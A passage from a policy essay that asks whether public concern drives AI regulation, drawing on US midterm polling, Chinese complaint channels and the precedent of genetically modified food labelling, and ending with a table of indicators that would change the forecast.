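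Age matters more for changes in opinion. If under-30s are a fifth of adults, the 16-point rise in their concern added about 3.2 points to the national figure but only 1.6 points to that of a midterm electorate. The youngest adults have even less effect on the electorate's average, since only 18 percent of people aged 18 and 19 voted in 2022, compared with 24 percent of those in their twenties, according to CIRCLE. The fall in concern among people aged 50 to 64 has received less publicity than young people's anger, but it changed the average voter's opinion more.

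Weighting the CHIP50 answers by the 2026 shares makes a bigger difference. Among all adults, 41 percent feared too little regulation and 27 percent feared too much, a gap of 14 points. In the midterm electorate, the figures would be about 43 and 24 percent, a gap of 19 points. Elected politicians will therefore probably face slightly more demand for rules than a poll of all adults would show.

The 2026 shares come from early voter polls. Deckman (2026), in *The Gen Z Midterm Vote*, notes that Pew's study of people confirmed to have voted will give firmer figures in spring 2027.

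### Pressure without competitive elections

China's government has reasons to respond to complaints even though it can't be voted out. Widespread anger can turn into protest and make local officials look incompetent to their superiors. Citizens can sue companies, call government hotlines and complain online, within limits set by censors.

These channels have already shaped AI rules. In 2019, law lecturer Guo Bing sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou for requiring visitors to use facial recognition. The case drew national attention, and in 2021 China's highest court issued rules limiting how businesses use the technology. In 2020, a magazine described how delivery companies' algorithms pushed riders to drive dangerously fast. Since 2022, rules on recommendation algorithms have required platforms to protect workers when assigning orders and setting pay and hours.

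In both cases people complained about companies, which is much safer than complaining about the state. A similar campaign against police use of facial recognition would have had little chance of success. The government also had its own reasons to restrain large technology companies in those years, so the complaints may have affected the timing and details of the rules more than the decision to act.

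High trust in AI in Chinese surveys is a poor predictor of whether China will regulate it. China has regulated recommendation algorithms and chatbots earlier and in more detail than the United States. Much of that law serves the government's wish to control information, which would exist even if nobody distrusted AI.

Public pressure reaches governments through different channels in other countries. In the United Arab Emirates, most residents are foreigners who can't vote but can leave, so the government may pay more attention to employers and investors than to opinion polls. Singapore holds elections, but the same party has governed since 1959. The 81 percent trust level among its citizens might reflect good regulation, or it might reflect that they have known no other government.

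### The precedent of genetically modified food

Europe and the United States faced a similar question in the 1990s, when companies began selling food from genetically modified crops. Majorities in both places wanted the food labeled, and American polls repeatedly put support at about nine in ten. A forecaster relying only on those polls would have predicted labels in both Europe and the United States.

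From late 1998 to 2004, the EU approved no new genetically modified crops, and since 2004 it has required labels and traceability. The United States decided in 1992 to treat food from these crops much like any other food. Congress didn't pass a disclosure law until 2016, and that law allowed companies to provide the information through a code that shoppers scan with a phone.

The difference began when food safety became a prominent public concern in Europe. In March 1996, after years of assurances that beef was safe, the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people. By the time genetically modified soya arrived in European ports that autumn, many people no longer trusted what officials said about food. Environmental groups campaigned against the soya, and supermarkets could easily remove modified ingredients because they offered shoppers no obvious benefit.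 National governments then blocked approvals in Brussels. Americans had no comparable scandal and mostly trusted their food regulator.

In September 2012, about six in ten California voters favoured a ballot measure to require labels on genetically modified food. Opponents spent around $45 million, roughly five times as much as supporters, and the measure narrowly lost in November. Vermont passed its own labelling law, but weeks after it took effect in 2016, Congress overrode state labelling rules with a weaker national law.

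This history fits poorly with the view that distrust alone forces rules, since large majorities in the United States got little of what they wanted for two decades. It fits just as poorly with the view that opinion never matters. The view that institutions decide fits best if it allows for luck, because Europe's rules owed a lot to a cattle disease unrelated to genetic modification. But two cases can't prove a general theory, and it is easy to identify the decisive step in hindsight.

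AI is also harder to avoid or give up than modified soya. Shoppers could easily avoid soya, but half of American adults now use chatbots and many would miss them, and someone who needs a job can't boycott AI in hiring. Data centres are more comparable to modified soya, because their noise and demand for power are local while the benefits go mostly to people elsewhere. That may be why opposition to data centres has already produced results while demands for rules on AI models have progressed more slowly.

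### What would change the forecast

Over the next two years, public pressure in the United States seems most likely to produce more local and state limits on data centres. Federal rules on how companies test and sell AI models will probably depend more on party leaders and the split within the industry than on voters. The EU already has its main AI law, so the public will matter mostly by accepting or resisting further delays to it. The thresholds in this table are judgement calls.

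| Indicator | Latest evidence | What would change the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| US voters who say AI drove their vote | 1 percent | 5 percent or more in several polls would make AI costly to ignore |
| Concern among Americans aged 50–64 | 47 percent, down from 59 percent in 2023 | A return to 59 percent would raise concern in the midterm electorate by about 4 points |
| Contests within one party | Most candidates backed by AI groups won their primaries | AI boosters losing primaries to sceptics, since dislike of the other party couldn't explain it |
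| Subject of local ballot measures | Data centres | Successful measures on AI in schools, hiring or policing |
| State powers over AI in the US | Disputed | A weak federal law that overrides state rules would close a channel, as it did for food labels |
| Complaints in China | Courts and regulators have acted against companies | Censors suppressing complaints about companies' AI, or officials accepting limits on their own |

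A disaster could quickly make all of these indicators out of date. It would create the most pressure if the victims were easy to identify, a particular company was clearly to blame, and officials had recently promised that the system was safe. Many small errors are less likely to create such pressure, even if they do more harm in total. For example, if a chatbot gave a thousand people in different towns the wrong advice about ibuprofen, most of them would never learn about the others.
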